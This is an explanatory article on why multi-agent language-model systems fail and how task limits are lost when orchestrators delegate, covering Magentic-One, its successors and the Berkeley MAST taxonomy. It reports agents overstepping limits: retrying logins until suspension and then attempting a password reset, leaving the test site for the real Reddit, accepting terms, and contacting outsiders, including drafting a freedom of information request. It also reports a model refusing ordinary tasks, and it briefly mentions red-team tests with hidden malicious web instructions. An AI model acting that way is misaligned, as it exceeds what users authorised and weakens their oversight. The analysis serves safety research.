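# Why multi-agent language-model systems fail, and what happens to task limits when work is delegated

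## Delegation between agents and the points where a limit can be lost

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text and, after training, can follow instructions, write code and answer questions. An agent is such a model working in a loop with tools. A prompt sets its task. The model produces a step, then software carries it out (a web search, a database query, a few lines of code) and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe the loop as planning, acting and observing in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia. They add that a verb like "plan" is shorthand for producing text that would pass for planning if a person had written it, and doesn't imply human-like thought.

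A multi-agent system is several agents that work on one task by exchanging messages. The usual reason for building one, given in the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is that a long task calls for so many different skills that they start to compete for room and attention in a single agent's prompt. Developers therefore split the work using an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns each part to a subagent and assembles the results. The brief is the orchestrator's written instructions to a subagent, and a handoff is any transfer of work or information from one agent to another. The trace is the software's full log of a run, including every message, tool call and result.

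Since 2024, researchers and developers have read such traces to find out why these teams fail. Much of what they found concerns wrong answers. Delegation also raises the separate question of whether a limit still binds when a person gives it to one agent and a different agent does the work.

### Three layouts

In an assembly line, each agent finishes its part and passes the result to the next. *Cut the Crap* (2024) describes the first agent turning the user's input into a new instruction, which it forwards. In MetaGPT, a system modelled on a software firm, the first agent is called the product manager, and an architect, an engineer and a tester follow.

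In a star arrangement, every subagent reports to a central orchestrator. The orchestrator splits the request, assigns the parts, tracks progress and decides whether to continue, change course or stop. *InconLens* (2026) lists this arrangement among the most widely used in practice.

In a hierarchy, subagents can create subagents of their own. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists hierarchy as one of six recurring forms and notes that production systems typically combine two or three of them.

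Papers sometimes classify the same system differently. *Cut the Crap* and *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) both class MetaGPT as a chain, while Qi and colleagues call it a hybrid because fixed procedures from above constrain its agents. Whether a limit survives delegation depends less on the label than on how many times agents rewrite the user's words. In a star, the central agent rewrites them once for each subagent. A chain of four agents has three handoffs, and a hierarchy adds a rewrite at every level.

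### Goals, limits and amounts

A task specification states the requirements and constraints of a task. A role specification does the same for one agent's position in the team. For example, it may say that the tester reports bugs and leaves fixing them to the engineer. Both can contain goals and scope limits. A goal is the result that should exist at the end. A scope limit constrains what an agent may do to reach that result, what it may act on, and how much effort it may use. An agent can reach the goal while breaking every limit, so a person who inspects only the finished product learns very little about whether the limits were kept.

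Some limits are never stated. For example, someone who sends a colleague to look up a price does not add that the colleague should not sign a contract while there. This mostly works between people because the colleague already understands the background. Whether an agent observes an unstated limit depends on what its model learned in training, and the risk that it won't recurs at each handoff, because an orchestrator can copy only stated limits into a brief.

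Limits on the kind of action also behave differently from limits on amount. "Do not edit files" limits the kind of action, so each action can be checked against it separately. Software can even enforce it by withholding the editing tool. The developer documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a document reviewer whose only tools are Read and Grep, a text search, so it can analyse the documentation but not change it. "Spend no more than five dollars" is a limit on amount. Checking each action separately is not enough, because the limit applies to the total, which in a team includes spending by agents that may not see what the others have spent. Caps on the number of tool calls or agents are also limits on amount.

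### A price check with three subagents

In an invented example, a buyer at a furniture maker types this request: "Find out what our three suppliers charge today for the 40 mm soft-close hinge. Look only, change nothing. Don't contact anyone. Keep it under five dollars." The buyer means the five dollars as a limit on the cost of the run. The buyer also assumes, without saying so, that nobody will open an account in the firm's name or reveal how many hinges the firm buys a year.

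The orchestrator sends out three subagents, one per supplier. Supplier A publishes its prices on a web page. Supplier B shows a price only to visitors who fill in a quote form. Supplier C's prices are in the firm's own purchasing system, and the subagent's login also lets it place orders there.

The buyer's limits can be lost when the orchestrator reads the request, when it writes the briefs, when a subagent acts, or when somebody checks the results. These four points are a way to organize the cases that follow. They do not come from a study, and no experiment has tested them.

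A limit can first be lost when the orchestrator reads the request. It might take "Keep it under five dollars" as a ceiling on the price of a hinge rather than on the cost of the run. It would then plan a search for cheap hinges, and the run would have no budget. It might also narrow "Don't contact anyone" to "send no emails", which would leave B's quote form outside the ban. A mistake at this stage spreads furthest because every brief derives from the same plan. Reid and colleagues similarly note that when an orchestrator splits a task poorly, it affects all the agents downstream.

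Even if the plan keeps all the limits, they can be lost when the orchestrator writes the briefs. A natural brief for supplier B would be "Find today's price for the 40 mm soft-close hinge and return the price, the currency and the date." This is a good brief for the goal, but it omits everything the buyer ruled out, and the subagent may have no other way to learn it. In Anthropic's system for building agents, a subagent normally starts with none of the parent's conversation (the exception is a "fork"), and the parent passes it only the text of the prompt. The documentation therefore tells developers to include file paths, error messages and decisions in that text. Limits belong there too. Other systems work similarly. Qi and colleagues describe a division in the AutoGen framework between commander agents, which deal directly with the user or the environment, and subordinates, which receive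 only intermediary context. Reid and colleagues write that delegates generally do not see the full task.

Whether a limit reaches a subagent can depend on how the user recorded it. The built-in subagents of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, inherit the permission rules of the parent conversation. But two of them start without the user's CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions in plain language. Anthropic leaves these files out to keep research fast and cheap. A permission rule that blocks the payroll folder therefore still applies to those two subagents, but a CLAUDE.md instruction to "stay out of the payroll folder" reaches them only if the orchestrator repeats it in the brief.

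A limit on an amount, such as a budget, can be lost even when it is copied word for word. If an orchestrator puts "keep it under five dollars" into three subagents' briefs, they can spend up to fifteen dollars between them. To keep the total under five, the orchestrator would have to divide the sum among them, or track their combined spending and stop them in time. Over-spawning, or creating more subagents than a task needs, can exceed a budget in the same way, even if each agent stays within its own limit. Anthropic found this fault in its own research system.

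In another case, the brief is complete and includes "do not contact the supplier". The subagent opens supplier B's page, finds a form but no price, and submits the form. The trace shows the limit near the top and the breach some way below. Reid and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could cause this. Agents can lose track of earlier instructions as the text they work with grows longer. Also, because a model samples its output at random, the same agent with the same brief may respect a limit in one run and break it in the next, so one run without a breach is weak evidence that the limit will hold. A third possibility is that the subagent reads the limit narrowly and doesn't count submitting a web form as contacting anyone. Withholding tools helps only in some cases. A read-only login would prevent the breach with supplier C, but with supplier B the subagent may need the same browser to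 read the page that it could use to submit the form.

The check on the subagent's result comes last. The subagent for B returns "2.85 dollars per hinge, quoted today", and the orchestrator puts the figure in the table. The figure is correct, but the line doesn't mention the form. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends subagents for side tasks that would flood the main conversation with search results and logs, because a subagent works in its own context and returns only the summary. This is sensible, but it also removes the evidence an orchestrator would need to notice a breach. The orchestrator is also unlikely to ask for more if Reid and colleagues are right that agents typically accept a flawed input from another agent without questioning it. A check at this stage can catch a wrong price before the buyer sees it, but even a perfect reviewer would be too late to stop the quote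 request from being sent or the money from being spent.

Supplier B may receive the same form in all of these variants, so only someone who reads the trace can tell whether the brief stated the limit clearly. If it didn't, the fix is to change how the orchestrator writes briefs. If it did, the fix is to change the subagent's tools or the model.

### How researchers turn traces into a taxonomy

Reid and colleagues define a failure mode as the specific mechanism through which a system can fail. They distinguish it from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it does. A failure taxonomy lists and defines failure modes, and building one usually starts with people reading traces.

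Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used a procedure from qualitative social research to produce MAST, the Berkeley taxonomy of 14 failure modes. It starts with open coding, in which readers work without a list of categories and briefly describe, in their own words, each place where a run goes wrong. On the hinge traces, they might write "brief omits the no-contact rule" and "subagent submits quote form". With each new trace, they compare the new notes with the old ones, merging notes that describe the same thing and splitting any that cover two. They stop at saturation, when further traces add nothing new. The resulting draft may make sense only to the people who wrote it, so three annotators independently labelled the same five traces, compared their labels, and added, removed or merged modes where they had disagreed. They then began a new round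 with new traces. Cemri and colleagues report a final agreement of 0.88 (Cohen's kappa).

Kappa corrects for luck. If a failure is rare, two labellers who answer "no" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if neither can recognise the failure. The formula removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

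A high percentage of agreement between labellers can mean nothing when the event is rare, as breaches of a limit may well be. Suppose two labellers go through 100 traces and mark whether an agent broke a scope limit. Each answers "yes" 20 times, and they agree on 15 of the "yes" traces and 75 of the "no" traces, so observed agreement is 0.90. By chance they would both say "yes" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both say "no" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If each labeller instead answers "yes" only five times, and never on the same trace, they still agree on 90 traces, but chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to about −0.05, slightly worse than guessing.

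The threshold for an acceptable kappa is a matter of convention. On a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values above 0.80 indicate almost perfect agreement and values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement. In a 2012 guide to kappa for clinical research, McHugh calls this scale too generous and places little confidence in results below 0.60. McHugh also doubts kappa's correction for chance agreement, which assumes that labellers guess independently. Trained labellers rarely do, so kappa may understate how well they agree. McHugh advises reporting the plain percentage of agreement alongside kappa.

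Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa covers three or more. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of the overhead of coordination in teams of agents, uses Fleiss' kappa for four expert annotators and reports a value of 0.398 on the dimension it calls grounding. That is inadequate by McHugh's standard, and it shows that experts with a shared list of labels can still label the same trace differently.

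Reading traces is slow, so researchers now often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used language models in some stages of building and evaluating its taxonomy. It also allows several labels for one failure, because several causes can interact. That suits the hinge case, where a brief that omitted the limit and a check of the summary alone may both have contributed. But the paper's corpus consists of runs that ended in an incorrect answer, so it would exclude a price check that returned three correct prices, one of them from a forbidden quote form.

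## Magentic-One in 2024: an early error analysis and actions nobody asked for

In November 2024 Microsoft Research released Magentic-One, a team of five agents for almost any kind of web or file task. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, analyses the agents' errors, and lists actions the agents attempted without being asked. Most of the team ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from spring 2024, so the scores are out of date. The unrequested actions remain more relevant, because Microsoft's later safeguards target the same kinds of action.

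### Two ledgers and a stall counter

Magentic-One is arranged as a star, with a central agent, the Orchestrator, directing four others. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens local files in a read-only viewer, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which contains no language model, simply runs them.

Suppose a user makes one of the paper's example requests, a short slide presentation on last month's AI safety papers. The Orchestrator first fills in a task ledger, a written working memory, with the facts it has, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Then it reads its team members' descriptions and adds a plan in ordinary prose. WebSurfer will find and download the papers, FileSurfer will extract the contents, and Coder will write a program that builds the slides. The plan is a hint that the agents don't have to follow exactly.

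Next, the Orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should go next? What instruction should that agent get? This instruction is the brief. WebSurfer turns each brief it receives into a single action, such as a click or a search, and returns a screenshot and a description of the page. Then the Orchestrator answers the five questions again.

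Whenever the answers show a loop or a lack of progress, a counter goes up by one. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator stops assigning work, considers what went wrong and what it could do differently, and revises the task ledger and plan. All agents then clear their contexts and start again. The run ends when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the team reaches a limit on attempts or time.

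Software enforces that cap on how much the system does, but the design has no comparable way to limit what kinds of action it takes. The task ledger holds facts, guesses and a plan, and none of the five questions is about whether the next step is allowed. An Orchestrator could still write "do not contact anyone" among the facts and copy it into every brief, but the procedure doesn't prompt it to. A limit that an agent learned only in conversation is lost at the next replanning.

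The ledgers did help the team get answers right. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose the next agent, performance on a set of test questions fell by 31%. Removing agents lowered it by 21% to 39%, though the remaining agents sometimes found substitutes. Without Coder and ComputerTerminal, FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output. Without FileSurfer, the team looked for an online PDF viewer. Nobody had forbidden this, but it complicates enforcing a limit by withholding a tool. A developer who removes the file viewer to keep a document private also has to consider the browser.

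### The scores in October 2024

Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One on three benchmarks. GAIA has 465 questions with short, checkable answers that may require browsing, code and file reading. AssistantBench has 214 time-consuming web questions, such as which supermarkets near a Chicago park sell ready-to-eat salad for under 15 dollars. WebArena has 812 tasks on imitation websites, including a shop and a forum. One version of the team used OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained for longer reasoning, for planning and coding.

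| Benchmark | GPT-4o only | With o1-preview | Best other system listed | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 32.3% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 92% |
| AssistantBench (partial credit) | 25.3% | 27.7% | 26.4% | not given |
| WebArena | 32.8% | not reported | 57.1% | 78.2% |

The o1-preview version has no WebArena score because the model refused 26% of the tasks on one site and 12% on another. One refused task was simply to create a group with some named members. The scores were soon out of date. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best GAIA entry had reached 80% by July 2025.

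Agents are scored on the benchmarks only for a correct answer or the right final state of a website, regardless of what else they did along the way. The scores also don't count money or time. Fourney and colleagues put these at perhaps several dollars and tens of minutes per task, so a single ordinary run could have used up the furniture buyer's five dollars.

### Ten codes from a language model

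Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o condense each task's log into a post-mortem that named a root cause and any contributing factors. GPT-4o then gave each post-mortem a few short labels without a predefined list. Because these first labels varied widely, it grouped them in batches and merged similar ones, repeating this until the set stabilized or it reached a maximum number of rounds. The researchers built the set from 200 random logs and then applied it to all the logs. The procedure resembles the open coding behind MAST, which Cemri and colleagues later applied to Magentic-One traces among others, except that a language model read the logs.

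The most common code was "persistent-inefficient-actions", for agents that kept repeating something that had already failed, such as the same search in the same words. The second was "insufficient-verification-steps", for tasks that the team marked complete without checking the result. The third was "inefficient-navigation-attempts", for agents that got lost in menus and tabs, especially on WebArena. Fourney and colleagues chart the average share of each code but give no counts. Their appendix has a slightly different order, with failure to use available tools and data third and navigation fourth.

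A less common error code, "ineffective-team-communication", is the closest to a failure of delegation. In one example, two agents searched the same order histories because the division of work was unclear. In another, the instructions were so vague that the team had to restart the task repeatedly.

These codes are rough evidence. GPT-4o powered most of the agents, and it also wrote the post-mortems, created the labels and applied them. Fourney and colleagues don't report how closely its labels matched a human reader's. One of the ten codes, "successful-task-completions", doesn't name an error. An example under it describes manuscript revisions that met all the editor's instructions, which doesn't obviously match any task in the three benchmarks.

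The analysis is even less useful for finding cases where agents broke limits, because GPT-4o was used to identify causes of failure. No code covers actions nobody asked for. The closest is "access-and-security-barriers", which treats a restriction as an obstacle to the task. If a team tried to log in so often that the site suspended the account, GPT-4o might apply this code or the one for persistent inefficiency. Either label would record a delay or a failure, but not whether the agents should have stopped.

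### Passwords, Reddit and a freedom of information request

Everything known about the unrequested actions comes from one paragraph on risks in the same paper. That paragraph includes no traces, and its only indication of frequency is "a handful" for the most serious kind. Fourney and colleagues write "the agents" throughout, so readers have to infer from the system's design which one acted.

During development, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to one of the WebArena sites. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password. The benchmark setup included instructions for logging in, so that was part of the job. But Fourney and colleagues mention no instruction about how many attempts were acceptable or whether the password was off limits, so the limit was apparently unstated. WebSurfer probably did the clicking,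 but it carries out one action per brief, so the Orchestrator probably chose the reset. That would place the loss at the first of the four points, where the orchestrator turns a request into a plan. The check on results didn't help either, because the agents responded to the suspension, a clear sign of trouble, by looking for a way around it.

Replanning may have made this more likely. After a few stalls the Orchestrator has to consider what to do differently, and a password reset is an obvious thing to try for a team that cannot log in. A person in this position would probably ask whoever had assigned the work, but the Orchestrator could choose only among its four agents. This link between stalling and overstepping is an inference from the design, and Fourney and colleagues don't test it.

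The second incident arose because WebArena's tasks call its test forum "Reddit", although the site runs on other software, Postmill, and only contains posts copied from Reddit. In some runs the agents noticed the difference and tried to do the work on the real Reddit, until a network block stopped them. They were following the request more literally than its writers had intended. The limit they crossed, to stay inside the test site, was again unstated, and the team again lost it when interpreting the request. The Orchestrator directs the other agents, so it probably made the decision. For the benchmark runs, Fourney and colleagues added a short explanation of Postmill to the prompt. That removes the confusion, but only the network block would stop an agent that went to Reddit for some other reason.

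The agents also accepted cookie notices and websites' terms and conditions without asking anyone. Whether this broke a limit is debatable. Most people click through such notices, but terms and conditions can create obligations for the user, who may have wanted to decide. If a limit was broken, it seems more likely to have been lost at the moment of acting, since a notice can appear on any page and WebSurfer can click it away. The same agents refused to solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Fourney and colleagues cite no instruction that would explain the difference, so it may come from the model's training.

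The researchers were most worried by cases that involved people outside the project. The agents tried to get help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and, in one case, drafting a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. A human researcher might reasonably do any of these things, and the paper mentions no earlier instruction against them. Contacting an author is a strategy for finding an answer, which again suggests that the idea came from the Orchestrator's plan, though Coder or WebSurfer could have written the text.

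The paper says this behaviour continued "until prompted otherwise". In Microsoft's announcement of the system, Fourney and colleagues write "until explicitly stopped". The first phrase suggests that someone added an instruction and the agents obeyed it, while the second could just mean that a person halted the run. If it was an instruction, this would be the only incident in which somebody stated the missing limit and the agents then followed it. Neither the wording of any instruction nor the number of runs that followed it has been published.

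The limit seems to have been unstated in all four incidents. Nothing suggests that an agent broke a written rule or that an orchestrator left one out of a brief. Delegation may not have contributed at all, since a single agent using GPT-4o and the same tools might also have tried to reset the password.

Most of the protection was outside the prompts. Fourney and colleagues ran every task in a container, which isolates software from the rest of the computer, and monitored the logs. They recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible and designing systems to pause for human input before a potentially damaging or irreversible action, such as sending an email, deleting a file or filing a form. Before the release, Microsoft also had people try to provoke failures. The testers tried to elicit harmful content, talk the model out of its safety rules, and mislead it with malicious instructions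 hidden in web pages, and they found no increased risk from the design. These tests don't address a team of agents that oversteps while carrying out a harmless request.

### Approval steps in the successors

In 2025, Mozannar and colleagues released Magentic-UI, which they adapted from Magentic-One. They cite the freedom of information request as an example of agents departing from what people want even when nobody is attacking them. In Magentic-UI, the user is a member of the team, and the Orchestrator can ask for help when the other agents are stuck, an option it lacked in the login case. In one test on 162 GAIA questions, a second copy of GPT-4o played a user with extra information about the task, and accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The team asked for help in only 10% of tasks, although the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18%.

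Before any work starts, the Orchestrator shows the user its plan, which the user can edit and must accept. A buyer would see then that the Orchestrator had misread "under five dollars". Approving the plan gives weaker protection against omitted limits, because the Orchestrator writes the actual instruction for each agent during the run and can still leave a limit out.

A separate check, the action guard, applies just before an agent acts. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For a click, which may be irreversible, a language model determines whether approval is needed. WebSurfer also needs permission to leave a list of allowed websites. These checks work even if the brief omits a limit. But the guard is designed to catch irreversible or harmful actions, and a user can forbid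 actions that are neither.

Approval also depends on the user's patience. In a study with 12 users, six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. Several supported approvals for payments. One participant noticed that the system was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official site but decided to trust it.

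Microsoft has since added the Magentic-One pattern to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. An example in Microsoft's documentation caps a run at 10 rounds, 3 stalls and 2 resets of the plan. Human review of the plan is off unless developers switch it on. Microsoft warns that the pattern is untested outside the original Magentic-One design. In a customer-service example from April 2026, Microsoft (2026) attaches the approval requirement directly to the refund tool, so an agent that was never told about refund limits would still have to wait for a person to approve a refund.

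Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes the next generation, released in May 2026. The orchestrator, MagenticBrain, hands browser tasks to Fara1.5 and was trained partly on examples of such handoffs. Both are small models. To keep prompts short, the surrounding software summarizes earlier interactions, and a task limit could be lost in those summaries too. The system runs in a sandbox and pauses for the user's approval at "critical points" such as payments and logins. In one screenshot, Fara1.5 stops at a LinkedIn sign-in, the kind of page where the 2024 agents had kept going.

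Microsoft Research has also adjusted these pauses so that they no longer block useful tasks such as filling in forms, which could include a quote request to supplier B. The announcement reports success rates on web tasks but not how often Fara1.5 misses a point where it should have stopped.

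## The Berkeley taxonomy of 14 failure modes

Cemri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know why teams of agents often did little better on benchmarks than a single agent. They had people read the logs of several systems before they used a model to label anything, whereas the error codes for Magentic-One came from a language model that read one system's logs. Their paper was published in March 2025, last revised in October 2025, and accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

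Based on that question, they count a run as a failure if the system doesn't achieve the task's objectives. The buyer's price check could therefore count as a success despite the forbidden quote form.

### From 150 traces to 1,642

Six annotators worked with about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, from five frameworks (ready-made software for running teams of agents). ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software firms and write small programs. HyperAgent repairs faults in existing code. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps on a user's behalf. AG2, developed from AutoGen, worked on maths problems.

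The list of modes changed several times. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an earlier version for the 2025 ICLR conference, has 18 modes in four categories, including one called "organizational breakdowns". In the agreement rounds, the three annotators used successive drafts with 18, 17, 17 and 14 modes.

Kappa rose from 0.24 in the first round, far below the 0.60 that McHugh treats as a minimum, to 0.88 in the end. Because the list changed between rounds, some of that rise may reflect the changes rather than better annotation. The final figure shows that three people who had helped settle the definitions could apply them consistently. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer could.

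Cemri and colleagues then built an LLM judge with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Given the definitions, some labelled examples and a full trace, it marks each of the 14 modes as present or absent. On traces that people had already labelled, its labels matched theirs 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most modes are absent from most traces. A further check on systems not used to build the taxonomy gave a kappa of 0.79.

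Once they had the judge, the researchers expanded the collection to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, adding Magentic-One and OpenManus, an open-source general-purpose agent system. They call this dataset MAST-Data.

People read the roughly 150 traces behind the taxonomy, but the released file of human labels covers only 19 traces, all from the agreement rounds. The labels on the 1,642 traces come from the judge, and the project's code repository, *MAST*, describes them that way. The percentages in the October 2025 version are therefore based on a language model's labels. The later discussion of the counts covers how much this matters.

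### The modes and their shares

Each mode has a code beginning with FM, for failure mode. The first digit gives the category: 1 for system design issues, 2 for misalignment between agents, and 3 for task verification. The shares below are from the October 2025 version.

| Mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FM-1.1 Disobey task specification | The system violates a stated constraint or requirement of the task | 11.8% |
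| FM-1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent departs from the duties or limits of its role, and may act as if it were another agent | 1.5% |
| FM-1.3 Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo steps they have already completed | 15.7% |
| FM-1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out and an agent goes back to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| FM-1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when they should stop and may carry on needlessly | 12.4% |
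| FM-2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| FM-2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or incomplete information when it could have asked | 6.8% |
| FM-2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the objective of the task | 7.4% |
| FM-2.4 Information withholding | An agent has important information but doesn't pass it on | 0.85% |
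| FM-2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it or recommended | 1.9% |
| FM-2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons towards one action and takes a different one | 13.2% |
| FM-3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives | 6.2% |
| FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the check on the result | 8.2% |
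| FM-3.3 Incorrect verification | Agents check the result, but the check is inadequate or wrong | 9.1% |

System design issues make up about 44% of the total, misalignment between agents about 32%, and verification about 24%. The categories reflect where Cemri and colleagues think a fault originates, which may not be where it appears. Step repetition happens during a run, for example, but they class it as a design issue because a developer could have given the agents a better way to track finished work.

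Several modes can also look the same from outside. Suppose the buyer's final table omits that supplier A's price applies only to orders of 500 hinges or more. The subagent may have seen this condition and not reported it, which is information withholding. The subagent may have reported it, and the orchestrator ignored it. Or the condition may have dropped out of the orchestrator's context before it wrote the table. A developer would need to fix each of these differently. This is the main practical argument for detailed modes, but the argument holds only if the labeller can tell from the trace which of the three happened.

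Under these definitions, "withholding" and "disobey" describe only what an agent failed to send or follow, although the words can also suggest intent. An agent that never mentions the minimum order gets the same label whether its model treated the condition as unimportant or the brief asked for only a price.

### What 11.8% is a percentage of

The 14 percentages add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so each is a share of all the failure labels rather than of runs. FM-1.1, disobeying the task specification, accounts for 11.8% of the labels.

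The difference can be large because one run can have many labels. In the first ten ChatDev runs in MAST-Data, the judge assigned 15 labels, counting only the twelve modes from FM-1.1 to FM-3.1. Three of these labels are FM-1.1, so that mode accounts for 20% of the labels but occurs in 30% of the runs. Nine of the 15 came from a single run, four other runs had one or two each, and five had none. The shares therefore give most weight to runs with many failures.

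The gap between a failure mode's share of labels and the share of runs it affects is probably larger in the March 2025 version. The 14 percentages in that version fit whole numbers exactly if there were 382 labels in total, 58 of them for FM-1.1. If these came from about 150 traces, with at most one FM-1.1 label per trace, then nearly 40% of the runs disobeyed a task specification, although FM-1.1's published share of labels was 15.2%. The counts of 382 and 58 are inferred from the percentages.

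Each label is also a yes or no for the whole trace. A run in which one agent broke one requirement gets the same FM-1.1 label as a run in which four agents broke ten, so even a table of rates per run would not show how often agents disobeyed the specification within a run.

The shares have changed twice since the paper first appeared:

| Version | Material | FM-1.1 | FM-1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, March 2025 | About 150 traces, five frameworks | 15.2% | 1.57% |
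| Second, 2025 | Over 200 tasks, seven frameworks | 10.98% | 0.50% |
| Third, October 2025 | 1,642 traces, seven frameworks | 11.8% | 1.5% |

All three sets of figures are still in circulation. Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing* calls FM-1.1 the most frequent mode, at 15.2%, which was correct for the first version. In the third version, FM-1.1 ranks fourth, after step repetition, reasoning-action mismatch and unawareness of termination conditions. Gradient Flow also describes the three categories as roughly equal, but system design issues are now almost twice as common as verification failures.

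Cemri and colleagues changed the mix of frameworks and tasks between March and October, so the fall in FM-1.1's share doesn't mean that agents became more obedient. A failure mode's share also depends on how many labels the other modes receive. Suppose that 15 of 100 labels are for FM-1.1, and the researchers then add a framework that produces 40 labels, all for step repetition. The share of FM-1.1 falls from 15% to under 11%, although agents disobeyed as many specifications as before.

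FM-1.2 has too few labels to support any trend. The percentages in the second version fit a total of 601 labels, of which three would be FM-1.2. In the first version, it would have six out of 382. The apparent two-thirds fall in its share could come from a difference of three labels.

### Differences between frameworks and models

Cemri and colleagues also report how often the systems failed at their tasks, with rates from 41% to 86.7%. AppWorld had the highest rate, on a set of especially hard tasks. The researchers warn against comparing these rates directly because the systems ran on different benchmarks. A system that fails at 41% of its maths problems isn't necessarily better than one that fails at 75% of its software repairs. Readers also can't combine the failure rates with the shares to work out how often a particular mode causes a run to fail, since a failed run may have several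 labels and a label doesn't establish what caused the failure.

The frameworks also failed in different ways. AppWorld runs often ended too early. Cemri and colleagues suggest this is because its agents are arranged in a star without a predefined workflow, which makes it less obvious when the work is finished. OpenManus and HyperAgent both tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent's checks were often wrong. These profiles would help each framework's developers decide what to fix, but they mix the effects of the framework with those of the task. For example, an agent repairing software has more opportunities to repeat a step, such as rerunning a failing test, than one answering a school maths problem.

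ChatDev and MetaGPT allow a fairer comparison because both ran the same programming tasks with GPT-4o. MetaGPT had less than half as many failures of system design and of coordination between agents, but more verification failures than ChatDev, which has separate phases for reviewing and testing code. Since the model and tasks were the same, these differences support one of the paper's main arguments, that failures depend partly on how developers arrange the agents and not only on the underlying model.

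Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT had fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That category includes FM-1.1 and FM-1.2, so how closely agents follow the same written roles can also depend on the model. The researchers list weak instruction-following as one possible cause of FM-1.1, along with poorly designed roles and workflows and unclear user prompts.

MAST-Data uses GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and models from the Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, the earliest from 2023. All of these models are now old, and none is from 2026. The definitions of the failure modes can still be useful for reading new traces, since a newer agent can also stop too early or ignore another agent's input. Each mode's share of failures is much less likely to hold for newer models. For instance, models that handle long texts better should lose less of the conversation history,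 which would raise every other mode's share even if nothing else changed.

### Missed requirements and crossed limits

FM-1.1 covers violations of a task's "constraints or requirements". Because it groups the two together, it can't show on its own whether limits still hold when work is delegated.

Suppose the buyer asks for the date of each price and the team leaves the dates out. The team has missed a requirement, and the buyer can fix this by asking again. In another run, the team supplies the dates but submits supplier B's quote form. This crosses a scope limit, and supplier B already has the firm's details. Both runs count as FM-1.1. Cemri and colleagues don't separate missed requirements from crossed limits in the 11.8%, so the figure can't show how often agents exceed their limits.

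Missed requirements probably account for most of it. The benchmarks in MAST-Data mainly require a product, such as a working program, corrected code or an answer to a maths question. A school maths problem sets almost no limits that an agent could overstep. AppWorld is a partial exception, because agents can change a simulated user's accounts, and its automatic tests check for unwanted changes as well as the intended result. Still, a low count of crossed limits in this data would mainly reflect how few limits the tasks contained.

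The 11.8% isn't an upper bound on crossed limits either, because a labeller could file a crossed limit under a different mode. If the buyer's orchestrator knew about the ban on contact but left it out of the brief, the natural label is information withholding. If the subagent was unsure whether a web form counted as contact and submitted it anyway, that looks like a failure to ask for clarification. If it concluded that it shouldn't submit the form and then did, the label is reasoning-action mismatch. If it started negotiating a discount with supplier B, the label is task derailment. A judge could also add FM-1.1 in each case, depending on whether it compares the subagent's actions with the buyer's original request or with the brief the subagent received.

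That choice matters for delegation because a subagent that never received the ban can follow its brief perfectly while the team as a whole disobeys the buyer. The label applies to the trace, so FM-1.1 alone doesn't show whether the limit was lost in the plan, the brief or the action. FM-1.1 together with information withholding suggests that the brief was at fault, while FM-1.1 with reasoning-action mismatch suggests that the subagent was. But the two labels might refer to unrelated events in the same run, so somebody still has to read the trace.

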